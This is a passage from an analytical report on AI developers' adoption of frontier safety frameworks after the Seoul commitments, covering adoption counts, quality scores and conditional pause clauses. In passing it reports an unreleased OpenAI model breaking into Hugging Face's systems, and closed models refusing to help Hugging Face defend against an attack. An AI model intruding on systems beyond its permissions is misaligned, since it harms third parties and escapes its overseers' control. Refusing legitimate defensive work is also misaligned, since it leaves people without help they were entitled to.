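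That sequence fits cascade theory better. Three of the nine leading developers had adopted frameworks, and many other companies then promised to do the same. But the governments of Britain and South Korea had organised the promise, so it is hard to tell how much of the pressure came from the three adopters. Any cascade in May 2024 was also one of promises, since none of the other six developers published a framework until Meta did in the week before the Paris deadline. The institute chose its nine companies with hindsight, because it was grading the leaders of 2026 rather than those of 2024.

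Sixty per cent of signatories have adopted a framework, but the share is much higher among American companies. This difference matters if companies mainly watch rivals in their own country. Nine of the eleven American signatories have adopted a framework, all except IBM and Inflection AI. Outside the United States, only three of nine have done so: Naver, G42 and Cohere. None of the three Chinese signatories has a framework on METR's list.

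The most natural denominator would be every developer that trains models above a certain size, whether or not it signed anything. California's law on frontier AI could supply the cut-off. According to *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the law applies to large developers that have trained, or are training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training. The law doesn't name these developers, so calculating a reliable share would require a current list of those above the threshold.

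A list of this kind would change the number of adopters too. NVIDIA counts as an adopter among the signatories, but Simkin and colleagues state that it is not developing any frontier models. Smaller signatories with frameworks might also fall below the cut-off, while large developers that never signed would join the group. The share of adopters could then be higher or lower than 60 per cent.

### How a deadline without a penalty worked

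As the Seoul summit closed, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that leading developers would publish frameworks before the French summit "unless they have already done so". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had therefore already met the deadline when they accepted it. The other thirteen companies had until 10 February 2025.

Companies could also expect an audience for their frameworks at the summit. In the UK government announcement of the commitments, one signatory said it looked forward to discussing its framework with other companies in France. A company that arrived without a framework would have faced rivals and officials who knew what it had promised. This may explain why four companies published in the six days up to 8 February rather than earlier in the preceding eight months.

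Governments did more to collect signatures for the commitments than to enforce them. Britain and South Korea announced the commitments, but France hosted the summit that served as the deadline. British officials were still adding companies three days before it. Of these late signatories, Magic already had a policy and NVIDIA soon produced one, but 01.AI and MiniMax did not.

Non-profits checked which companies had published frameworks. METR named the signatories that had not published a framework, though it added that listing one did not mean endorsing it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also graded the original sixteen companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced the results on 19 February. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

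METR counted ten of the original sixteen signatories as having published a framework, while The Midas Project judged that ten had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta and xAI belong to both groups because each had published a document that The Midas Project's tracker rated incomplete. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, summarises the tracker's findings as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short. The last figure matches the number of original signatories without a framework on METR's list.

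Of the original sixteen companies, 63 per cent adopted a framework, but at most 38 per cent kept the whole promise. If a tipping point requires companies to accept the standard and not just publish something, the lower figure, which is still slightly above one-third, is the better guide.

The Midas Project's grades came too late to explain the frameworks that companies published before the summit, though those companies may have expected outsiders to check and wanted to avoid a bad result. Once published, the grades had no visible effect on the companies without a framework. None of the six original signatories missing from METR's February 2025 count had been added by December. Either public criticism didn't trouble these companies, or there was too little of it to change their decisions.

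A deadline can also lose its force once it passes. Companies could avoid embarrassment by publishing before 10 February. Those that missed the date had no second deadline to meet, and publishing in April brought them little more credit than publishing in October.

### What happened to the promise after Paris

Neither the Paris summit nor the next one, in India (19 and 20 February 2026, according to ITU), appears to have added a new deadline to the commitments. The UK government's official page shows no update after the four late signatories joined.

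There is also little sign that governments used the Paris summit to review who had complied. Later in 2025, the ITU took its figures from The Midas Project's tracker. It would probably have used an official count if the organisers had published one. Delegates may have raised the matter in private, but that would not have prompted the public comparison that the original deadline did.

The number of adopters then stayed the same. METR counted twelve in December 2025, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks the same month. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu AI and Mistral still had no published framework sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had none either.

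The institute's index does not cover 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute. It therefore indicates at least twelve adopters in mid-2026, though there may be a few more. Even if all four have published frameworks since December 2025, California's law took effect in the same period, so their adoption would be weak evidence of a delayed cascade.

Existing adopters kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic had published two main versions by the end of 2024. METR lists two more from the spring of 2025 and five from February 2026 onwards, the latest numbered 3.4. OpenAI issued a second version in April 2025, and Google DeepMind issued a third in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance dates in the United States and Europe approached.

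Almost all of the new documents came from companies that already had a framework, so their continued appearance doesn't show that the norm was still spreading. Not every revision made a framework stricter. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors might do.

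## Late and thin frameworks

The count of twelve adopters includes every signatory that published a safety framework, whatever the framework contains. That rule is easy to apply, but it counts a draft with placeholders for thresholds the same as a policy that its company has revised several times. A thin framework is too vague or narrow to show what the developer would do when a model reaches a risk threshold. If most adopters have thin frameworks, the count overstates how far the norm has spread.

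Under the stricter test in the Seoul text, a framework needs thresholds, safeguards and a plan for when the safeguards fall short. It is debatable whether the frameworks from xAI, NVIDIA, IBM and Samsung meet this test.

### xAI's draft

xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft. In it, xAI (2025) stated that the framework would apply only to future models not yet in development, and that it planned to release an updated version within three months. The file name contains the date 10 February 2025, the first day of the summit, so the update was due by about 10 May. xAI repeated the three-month promise in a copy dated 20 February, which moved the date to about 20 May. The final version is dated 20 August, three months late even on the more generous reading.

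The draft was limited to future models, so on a plain reading it left out the two that mattered at the time, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Both began training around September 2024, according to a disclosure that xAI attached to a later version. The first model in that disclosure to begin training after the draft was Grok 4.1, around May 2025.

The draft named six benchmarks, or standard tests, for dangerous knowledge and skills in biology and cybersecurity. It gave each threshold as "X%", with an example figure. Two of the examples would have been demanding limits, because existing models already exceeded them. The example for Cybench, a set of 40 professional hacking challenges, was 30 per cent, when the leading model already scored 35 per cent. For a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology it was 65 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 82.2 per cent. xAI also wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only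 if Grok stayed within the stated thresholds, though it allowed for releases whose benefits outweighed the risks. But it left the actual thresholds to a later version and admitted that its plans for loss of control were not fully developed.

The draft committed xAI to less than SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks, later assumed. SaferAI said that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. But xAI had offered those figures only as examples, for models that did not include Grok 4, so none applied to it. SaferAI also criticised the company for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, a document that reports a model's test results, despite a commitment to share them. The draft only listed benchmark results among the information xAI "may publish".

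In the final version, xAI set two numerical criteria for deployment. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both criteria measure how a model behaves after xAI has trained it and added safeguards. xAI removed its example thresholds for what a model is capable of. It set no threshold for cyberattacks and relied on its models' refusal of criminal requests, on the grounds that outside testers had found the models less able than a human professional.

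xAI also weakened some of its promised responses. In the draft, it would immediately notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. In the final version, it "may" do so if it decides this is warranted.

METR (2025) counted xAI's draft as one of twelve frameworks in March. If xAI is counted only from its August version, there were eleven adopters at the end of March and the twelfth followed almost five months later, in a period without a common deadline. That timing would fit slightly better with a norm that was still spreading. But xAI had already promised to finish the document, first at Seoul and again in the draft, so the August version is poor evidence of pressure from other adopters.

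### NVIDIA, IBM and Samsung

NVIDIA had a better excuse for being late, since it joined the signatories only three days before the summit and published its framework within about seven weeks. The framework gives each model a risk score that determines who must approve it. Level MR4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit. At MR5, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve the assessment. High-risk models also face stricter constraints on development and operation.

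This sets out a threshold and a response, but the response is mainly approval at a more senior level. An outsider can tell who would decide about an MR5 model, but not what would lead the committee to refuse it. METR also notes that NVIDIA and Cohere give weight to risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophic ones, whereas the Seoul text asks for a focus on severe risks.

The document METR lists for IBM summarizes existing governance practices. It may be accurate and useful, but it does not meet the Seoul text's central request for thresholds and a plan for what to do when a model crosses one.

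IBM's case also shows that a company's documents can be a poor guide to its practices. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their 2023 pledges, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting their limitations. IBM scored 53.3 per cent, NVIDIA 50 per cent and Cohere about 43 per cent, yet METR lists NVIDIA and Cohere as adopters and leaves IBM out. The scores suggest that some companies on METR's list publicly do no more about safety than IBM does. They don't make IBM an adopter, because the pledges differ from the Seoul commitments and the evidence stops at the end of 2024.

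Samsung published what it calls a safety framework, but the framework covers AI that runs on devices. Models small enough to run on a phone are generally much less capable than the large models that run in data centres, and the Seoul commitments concern the most capable models. The document is therefore too narrow to fulfil those commitments.

SaferAI treated IBM and Samsung as METR did. It neither scored their documents nor included the companies among the six signatories that had published nothing.

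### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI's 2025 study scored all twelve adopters on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds known and unknown risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and the measurable thresholds that follow from this.
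- Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who checks them, and what the company tells the public.

Each framework received a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. A score of 10 means that the company barely acknowledges the matter, 25 that it addresses it in part with limited information, and 50 that it gives decent information with important gaps. Statements worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

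Meta scored 41 per cent for risk modelling, which means setting out the steps by which a model could contribute to a disaster. This was the highest score among the twelve companies. Meta's framework commits the company to "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios pertaining to each of our catastrophic outcomes" and describes the scenarios. In one, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network and completes the whole operation without human help. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were, or undertook to feed the results of adversarial testing back into them, which helps to explain why even the best score was below half.

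Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. OpenAI scored 33 per cent. xAI scored 16 per cent overall and 5 per cent for risk treatment, the lowest of any company in that dimension.

These numbers are low partly because SaferAI set a standard it calls aspirational, which includes practices that other industries took decades to develop. A fairer comparison may be with what AI companies already do. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. All of that material was public, and any company could have copied it. If early adopters had strongly influenced later ones, more of it would probably have spread.

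The scores also have weaknesses as a way to compare companies. SaferAI checked whether a commitment existed without judging its quality, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set far too high. It read only the frameworks, so a company with careful internal practices but a short document would score badly. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent. The study discloses this, but it is a reason to treat that score with some caution.

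Small differences between companies' scores mean little. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta made firmer commitments, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also rates developers but uses broader criteria, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

### The panel's grades in 2026

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked experts to grade nine leading developers on their frameworks. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Zhipu AI and Alibaba have no framework but each received a D-, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

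Seven researchers and governance experts sat on the panel, though not every reviewer graded every subject. They received the evidence collected up to 3 June and graded each company against an absolute standard, not against the other companies. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

The reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and external reviews. They credited Meta with strong threat modelling but criticised it for undisclosed thresholds and inadequate treatment of chemical and biological risks. According to one reviewer, xAI lacked "a defined decision-making authority" and any body to audit or oversee its decisions, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

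These grades support SaferAI's scores less than they seem to, because the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on its evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. Where the two agree, they may have read the same material in the same way. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. Reviewers set their own weights and their grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far a missing threshold lowered a company's grade.

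### Whether later adopters do less

If later companies published mainly to avoid embarrassment, their frameworks should be thinner than those written before anybody asked for one. The table lists the adopters in order of first publication.

| Order | Developer | SaferAI score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| 2 | OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
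| 3 | Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| 4 | Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| 5 | Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| 6 | Meta | 21% | C- |
| 7 | G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| 8 | Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| 9 | Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| 10 | Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| 11 | xAI | 16% | D |
| 12 | NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |

The three companies that published before Seoul average 29 per cent, and the other nine average about 16 per cent. The later a company published, the lower the panel's grade, although five companies are too few to show much.

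But most of the gap comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, the third to publish, scored less than Meta and G42. Among the nine later adopters, scores do not fall with time. Magic and Naver published first and scored 11 and 10 per cent, while the seven that published around the Paris summit average 17 per cent. Magic's case counts against treating voluntary adoption as a sign of commitment, because it wrote its policy before it signed anything and still produced one of the thinnest of the twelve frameworks.

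The early companies also had more time to improve their documents. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company had revised repeatedly over about twenty months. Comparing first versions would be fairer, but SaferAI scored later ones.

Companies that signed the White House pledges later also showed less public evidence of meeting them. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the eight pledges into 30 indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The first group averaged 69 per cent, the second averaged 44.6 per cent, and Apple scored 13.3 per cent.

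Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the study, so its score is not very informative. Time explains less of the gap between the July and September signatories, which signed two months apart and both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pledges were closer to what the July companies already did. Some September signatories did not mainly develop models, so pledges such as protecting model weights suited them poorly.

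Another explanation is that the early signatories were a different kind of company. Six of the seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, and those six had the highest scores in the study, averaging 74.4 per cent. None of the later signatories were members. Inflection AI is the only company that helps separate the two explanations, because it signed early but did not belong to the forum. It scored 36.7 per cent, below the average for the September group. One company can't settle the question, but its score suggests signing early mattered less than the resources and interests that forum members shared.

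The safety frameworks show the same division. The six forum members among the adopters average 24 per cent on SaferAI's scale, and the other six average 14. Date still matters among the members, as the three that published before Seoul average 29 per cent and the other three average 19. Later adopters tend to do less, but much of the difference reflects whether they are forum members.

### Counting adopters more strictly

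Under a stricter rule, a company would count only if its framework states a threshold and what the company will do when a model reaches it. The first three frameworks qualify, since METR based its March 2025 checklist on what they had in common. The five later frameworks that gave conditions for halting deployment also qualify if they set thresholds, which would bring the total to eight companies, one more than the seven needed for a third of the signatories.

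The date hardly changes whichever companies are counted. Only five had published frameworks by the end of January 2025, so the seventh must have qualified in February or March.

A stricter version of the rule would also require conditions for halting development. Only four of the later frameworks had them, so at most seven companies would have passed in March 2025, just enough to reach a third. Since then, Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, and Google DeepMind has effectively voided its own, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Without these two companies, the count falls to at most five, which is below a third.

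Even a company that passes may reveal little about where its thresholds lie. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. There is a good reason for secrecy about weapons, but it means the public has to trust others to notice when a model crosses a threshold.

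Another way to count is to include only companies that reach a minimum score. The table applies several possible minimums to SaferAI's results and shows, for each one, when the seventh passing company first published its framework.

| Minimum score | Adopters that pass | When the seventh published |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3–8 February 2025 |
| 10% | 11 | 3–8 February 2025 |
| 15% | 9 | About 9 February 2025 |
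| 18% | 7 | About 9 February 2025 |
| 20% | 5 | Not reached |
| 25% | 2 | Not reached |

At least a third of the signatories meet any minimum score up to 18 per cent, the median, but fewer than a third meet a higher one. There is no principled reason to set the minimum at 18. The most natural choice may be 25 per cent, the score SaferAI gives when a company partly addresses a matter. Only Anthropic and OpenAI, a tenth of the signatories, reach it.

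Of the nine leading developers that the institute graded, three have a C or better. That share is again exactly at the one-third threshold, and a slightly higher standard would put it below.

A quality rule therefore either leaves the supposed tipping point in the same crowded week or removes it. All these scores also date from after the event, so they can't show what other companies thought of the frameworks in February 2025. A company that saw seven rivals publish may not have read their frameworks closely enough to know that some were thin, and might have felt the same pressure even if it had.

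### Whether thin frameworks improve

A thin first framework may still be a step towards a better one, because once a company has published it, outsiders have a text to criticise and staff have to maintain it. The Seoul text allows for this by letting approaches evolve. Meta and xAI can be used to test this, because both published around the deadline and have since revised their frameworks.

Meta published its first framework with an argument for releasing models openly. Meta's announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), described open-source AI as "not optional" and essential to American leadership in technology. In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with one that its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls significantly updated and more rigorous. The new version covers more types of risk and, according to Meta, defines threat models, testing procedures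 and thresholds for deployment. Meta also says it followed the new framework when it tested its model Muse Spark before and after adding safeguards.

Outside reviewers partly agreed. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's overall ranking, and the institute listed Meta's fuller account of risks and threats as progress. But the institute's panel found that Meta had retreated from earlier commitments to pause, and that its framework gave the board no power over deployment.

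xAI's record is harder to defend. Its four versions grew more formal while their thresholds became harder to check.

| Version | Numerical thresholds | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, draft | Examples only | Safeguards count as adequate only within the thresholds, with possible exceptions |
| August 2025 | Two | Criteria for deployment, weighed with other factors |
| December 2025 | The same two | As before, with reviews before deployment |
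| June 2026 | None | xAI proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable |

In December 2025 xAI kept both numbers and added periodic audits, but assigned the audits to the "risk owners", the people already responsible for managing the risks. It also said the framework complied with California's law.

The June 2026 version improves on the earlier ones. xAI (2026) now covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It also commits to developing, releasing or using a model only if xAI has determined that the risks are acceptable, which is close to what paragraph IV of the Seoul text requires and stronger than anything in the earlier versions. But the document refers to thresholds and tiers of risk without stating any. Nobody outside xAI can check whether it considers a risk acceptable,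 whereas a reader with the test results could have checked whether Grok exceeded the earlier limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions. The panel finished collecting evidence before this version appeared, so its D applies to the earlier text.

Both companies revised their frameworks while laws on the subject were taking effect, and xAI borrowed its four risk categories from a European code of practice. The revisions are therefore weak evidence that publishing a thin framework leads a company to write a better one on its own.

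The evidence from the companies with the thinnest frameworks supports the theory even less. A version of METR's list from after xAI's August revision shows an update for only four of the twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Cohere, Naver and Magic, which had the three lowest scores, were still using their first versions.

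## Which developers are critical, and which of them adopted

Critical developers are those whose absence would compromise the norm's purpose. Counting frameworks, even strictly, doesn't identify them because it gives every company the same weight. The norm would lose a great deal if OpenAI withdrew its framework, but little if Samsung never wrote a fuller one.

A developer can be critical because its models are likely to be the first that could cause severe harm, because it releases open weights close behind the frontier that let people avoid other companies' safeguards, or because other companies follow its example. Different companies meet different criteria, so whether the critical developers have adopted safety frameworks depends on which criterion is used.

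### Nine leading developers

The Future of Life Institute records which of the nine companies it covers signed the Seoul commitments and which had published a framework by 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Signed | Published a framework | Putting it into practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Most measures in operation |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Most measures in operation |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | In progress |
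| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | In progress |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | In progress |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | |
| Mistral | Yes | No | |
| DeepSeek | No | No | |
| Alibaba | No | No | |

Five of the nine developers published frameworks, two signed without publishing one, and two did neither. The last column is less reliable than the others because it relies partly on companies' own accounts, such as Anthropic's answer to the institute's survey.

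The institute chose the nine developers partly on capability, starting from the Arena leaderboard of 11 April 2026. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models, and included at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time, and left out Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that had some of the strongest open-weight models later in the year.

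### Developers that could cause the harm first

By late 2026 the leading American companies were well ahead of the rest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between. A recent change to the index accounts for a little of this gap, because Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the benchmarks it added.

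The leaders' models also have the abilities that safety frameworks are meant to control. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026.

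Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have safety frameworks. If only the developers that could cause severe harm first are critical, every critical developer had adopted a framework by early February 2025, when Meta published its own.

A critical developer's absence would compromise the norm, but adoption has not been enough to prevent harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had had a framework for more than two years by then.

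The group of critical developers can also change. Meta and xAI each moved several places in the institute's safety ranking within half a year, and capability rankings can change as quickly. A company without a framework could take the lead, and its adoption would then become critical to the norm.

### Developers that release open weights

If Claude refuses to help someone write malware, that person can download an open-weight model instead, run it on their own or rented computers, and remove its safeguards. The refusal then matters only if the open model is much less capable.

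@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on a study by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help when it came under attack. Their safeguards led them to refuse, so Hugging Face turned to GLM, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to defend itself. The case illustrates how quickly a user can get round a closed model's refusal, and that open weights can help defenders.

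How much this weakens the norm depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, looked only at cybersecurity and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model. Tom's Hardware reports a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla and suggests that Chinese models could have fallen further behind since.

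| Source | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | 3–6 months |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Chinese models, after new restrictions | Up to 9 months |

The estimates range from three to nine months partly because they measure different things. Barry's estimate is the most relevant to safety frameworks, since most of them cover the risk of cyberattacks. A model can come close to the frontier on general tasks and still be much worse at finding security flaws.

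If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind, one would match Astra's cyber abilities in about March or April 2027, counting from OpenAI's announcement. A nine-month lag would move the date to June. This projection is rough because the threshold in OpenAI's framework is not a score on Barry's scale, and the lag could change. Still, it suggests that one company's safeguards can keep an ability from the public for months rather than years.

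Most of the companies behind the strongest open-weight models have no framework. @IT reports that RedMonk found nearly all of these models were Chinese. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework in June 2026. Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, never signed the Seoul commitments and are not among the twelve adopters METR counted in December 2025. The evidence on these two companies is weaker than the institute's finding about Z.ai, because METR's count is a year old and the institute did not examine either company.

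NVIDIA and Amazon are exceptions. Both have frameworks, although NVIDIA develops the open-weight Nemotron models and Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the frontier. Meta used to be the most prominent Western company releasing open weights, but it has since moved to a closed model, Muse Spark. Some of the American companies that still release open weights have adopted frameworks, while the leading Chinese ones have not.

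Many businesses already use the Chinese models. RedMonk cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Chinese models' share of the text that businesses processed through OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. Price probably explains much of the rise, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8. The rise shows that businesses can switch easily, though not that any switched to avoid safeguards.

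Two practical limits make the open-weight developers somewhat less critical. Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run on their own machines, so an attacker would need access to much more computing power to remove its safeguards. Some people who dispute Anthropic's warnings about open weights also point out that making a biological or nuclear weapon requires far more than information. Neither limit does much to prevent cyberattacks, because an attacker can rent the computers and doesn't need a laboratory.

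### Developers whose example others follow

A company can influence others without being the most powerful. Finnemore and Sikkink note that New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later, even though some of the movement's founders came from those two countries. Among AI developers, Anthropic has the best claim to have set an example, because it published the first framework.

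Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists setting an example, alongside technical work and lobbying, as one of the ways the company hopes to bring the rest of the industry up to the standards it recommends. If this works, weakening the policy could do harm beyond Anthropic's own models, because other companies may follow that example too.

AI companies sometimes follow one another quickly. In July 2026, after the White House threatened restrictions on Chinese models, NVIDIA's chief executive published a letter against regulating open models. Google and OpenAI were not among the first signatories but signed the next day, and 235 companies had signed by the end of that week, @IT reports. But signing a letter requires almost nothing of a company, and this one defended the companies' freedom instead of limiting it.

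No Chinese company is on METR's list, so a Chinese developer that looks to its nearest rivals sees none following the norm. A respected Chinese adopter might influence other Chinese developers, as South Africa influenced its neighbours on land mines. Z.ai is the most likely candidate. It signed at Seoul nine months before any other Chinese company, and it was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the institute's index to answer the 2026 survey. It is unknown whether Moonshot or DeepSeek would follow it.

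### How a holdout can release adopters from their promises

A holdout can also weaken other companies' frameworks, because some companies' promises depend on what their competitors do.

OpenAI included such a clause in its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that capability. It may do so only if:

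- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the same conditions more briefly. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but it began rewriting the framework in August.

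OpenAI reasons that a rival's release would raise the existing risk in the world and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If anyone can get dangerous help from another model, a refusal by ChatGPT prevents less harm. By the same reasoning, a more dangerous rival release makes the first condition easier to meet, because OpenAI's own model then adds less to the total risk. The third condition keeps OpenAI above its rival's level, but the minimum still depends on the rival.

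Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes when Anthropic will hold itself to a higher standard. The wording below comes from version 3.4 (July 2026).

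| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and deployment until it can |
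| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The word "all" gives a single holdout a lot of influence. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, three with strong safeguards and one without. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because one competitor lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic therefore no longer has to delay its model, even though the other three competitors fully meet the norm. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

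For now, a company such as Moonshot is unlikely to determine whether the clause applies, because Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model is demanding. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have reached about twice its earlier pace, plausibly because AI does the research. The clause also covers competitors that will "soon" develop such a model, but it does not define "soon". If it means within a year, a company six to nine months behind could count.

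OpenAI's clause could apply sooner, because a rival's model only has to reach High capability in one kind of risk. An open-weight model could do that while still trailing the frontier. When OpenAI's safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers how dangerous other companies' models are and "any public evidence of the safeguards" on them. A company without a framework offers less of this evidence, so OpenAI may find it harder to credit that company's safeguards.

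However, a developer that has published a framework but has weak safeguards could trigger either clause, just as a holdout could. The critical developers under these clauses are therefore those that reach a dangerous level of capability without adequate protection. A framework matters only if it leads them to add that protection or helps others see it.

Holdouts also affect how much security Anthropic recommends for the industry. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable likely attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Each capable developer or government that stays out may therefore make the norm more demanding for those that join.

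Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. One of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor adds that Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently expressed similar concerns.

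Critics objected to both companies' clauses. They criticized OpenAI's as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). These two companies, Google DeepMind and Meta all retreated from pledges to pause, which reviewers in the institute's 2026 index called a "moving goalpost" that had undermined frameworks across the board.

People close to the debate disagree about how much Anthropic changed its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the new policy's lead author, says that every version had allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a firm promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on LessWrong replies to the post that the old policy clearly read as unconditional, and that making it conditional is "of course massive".

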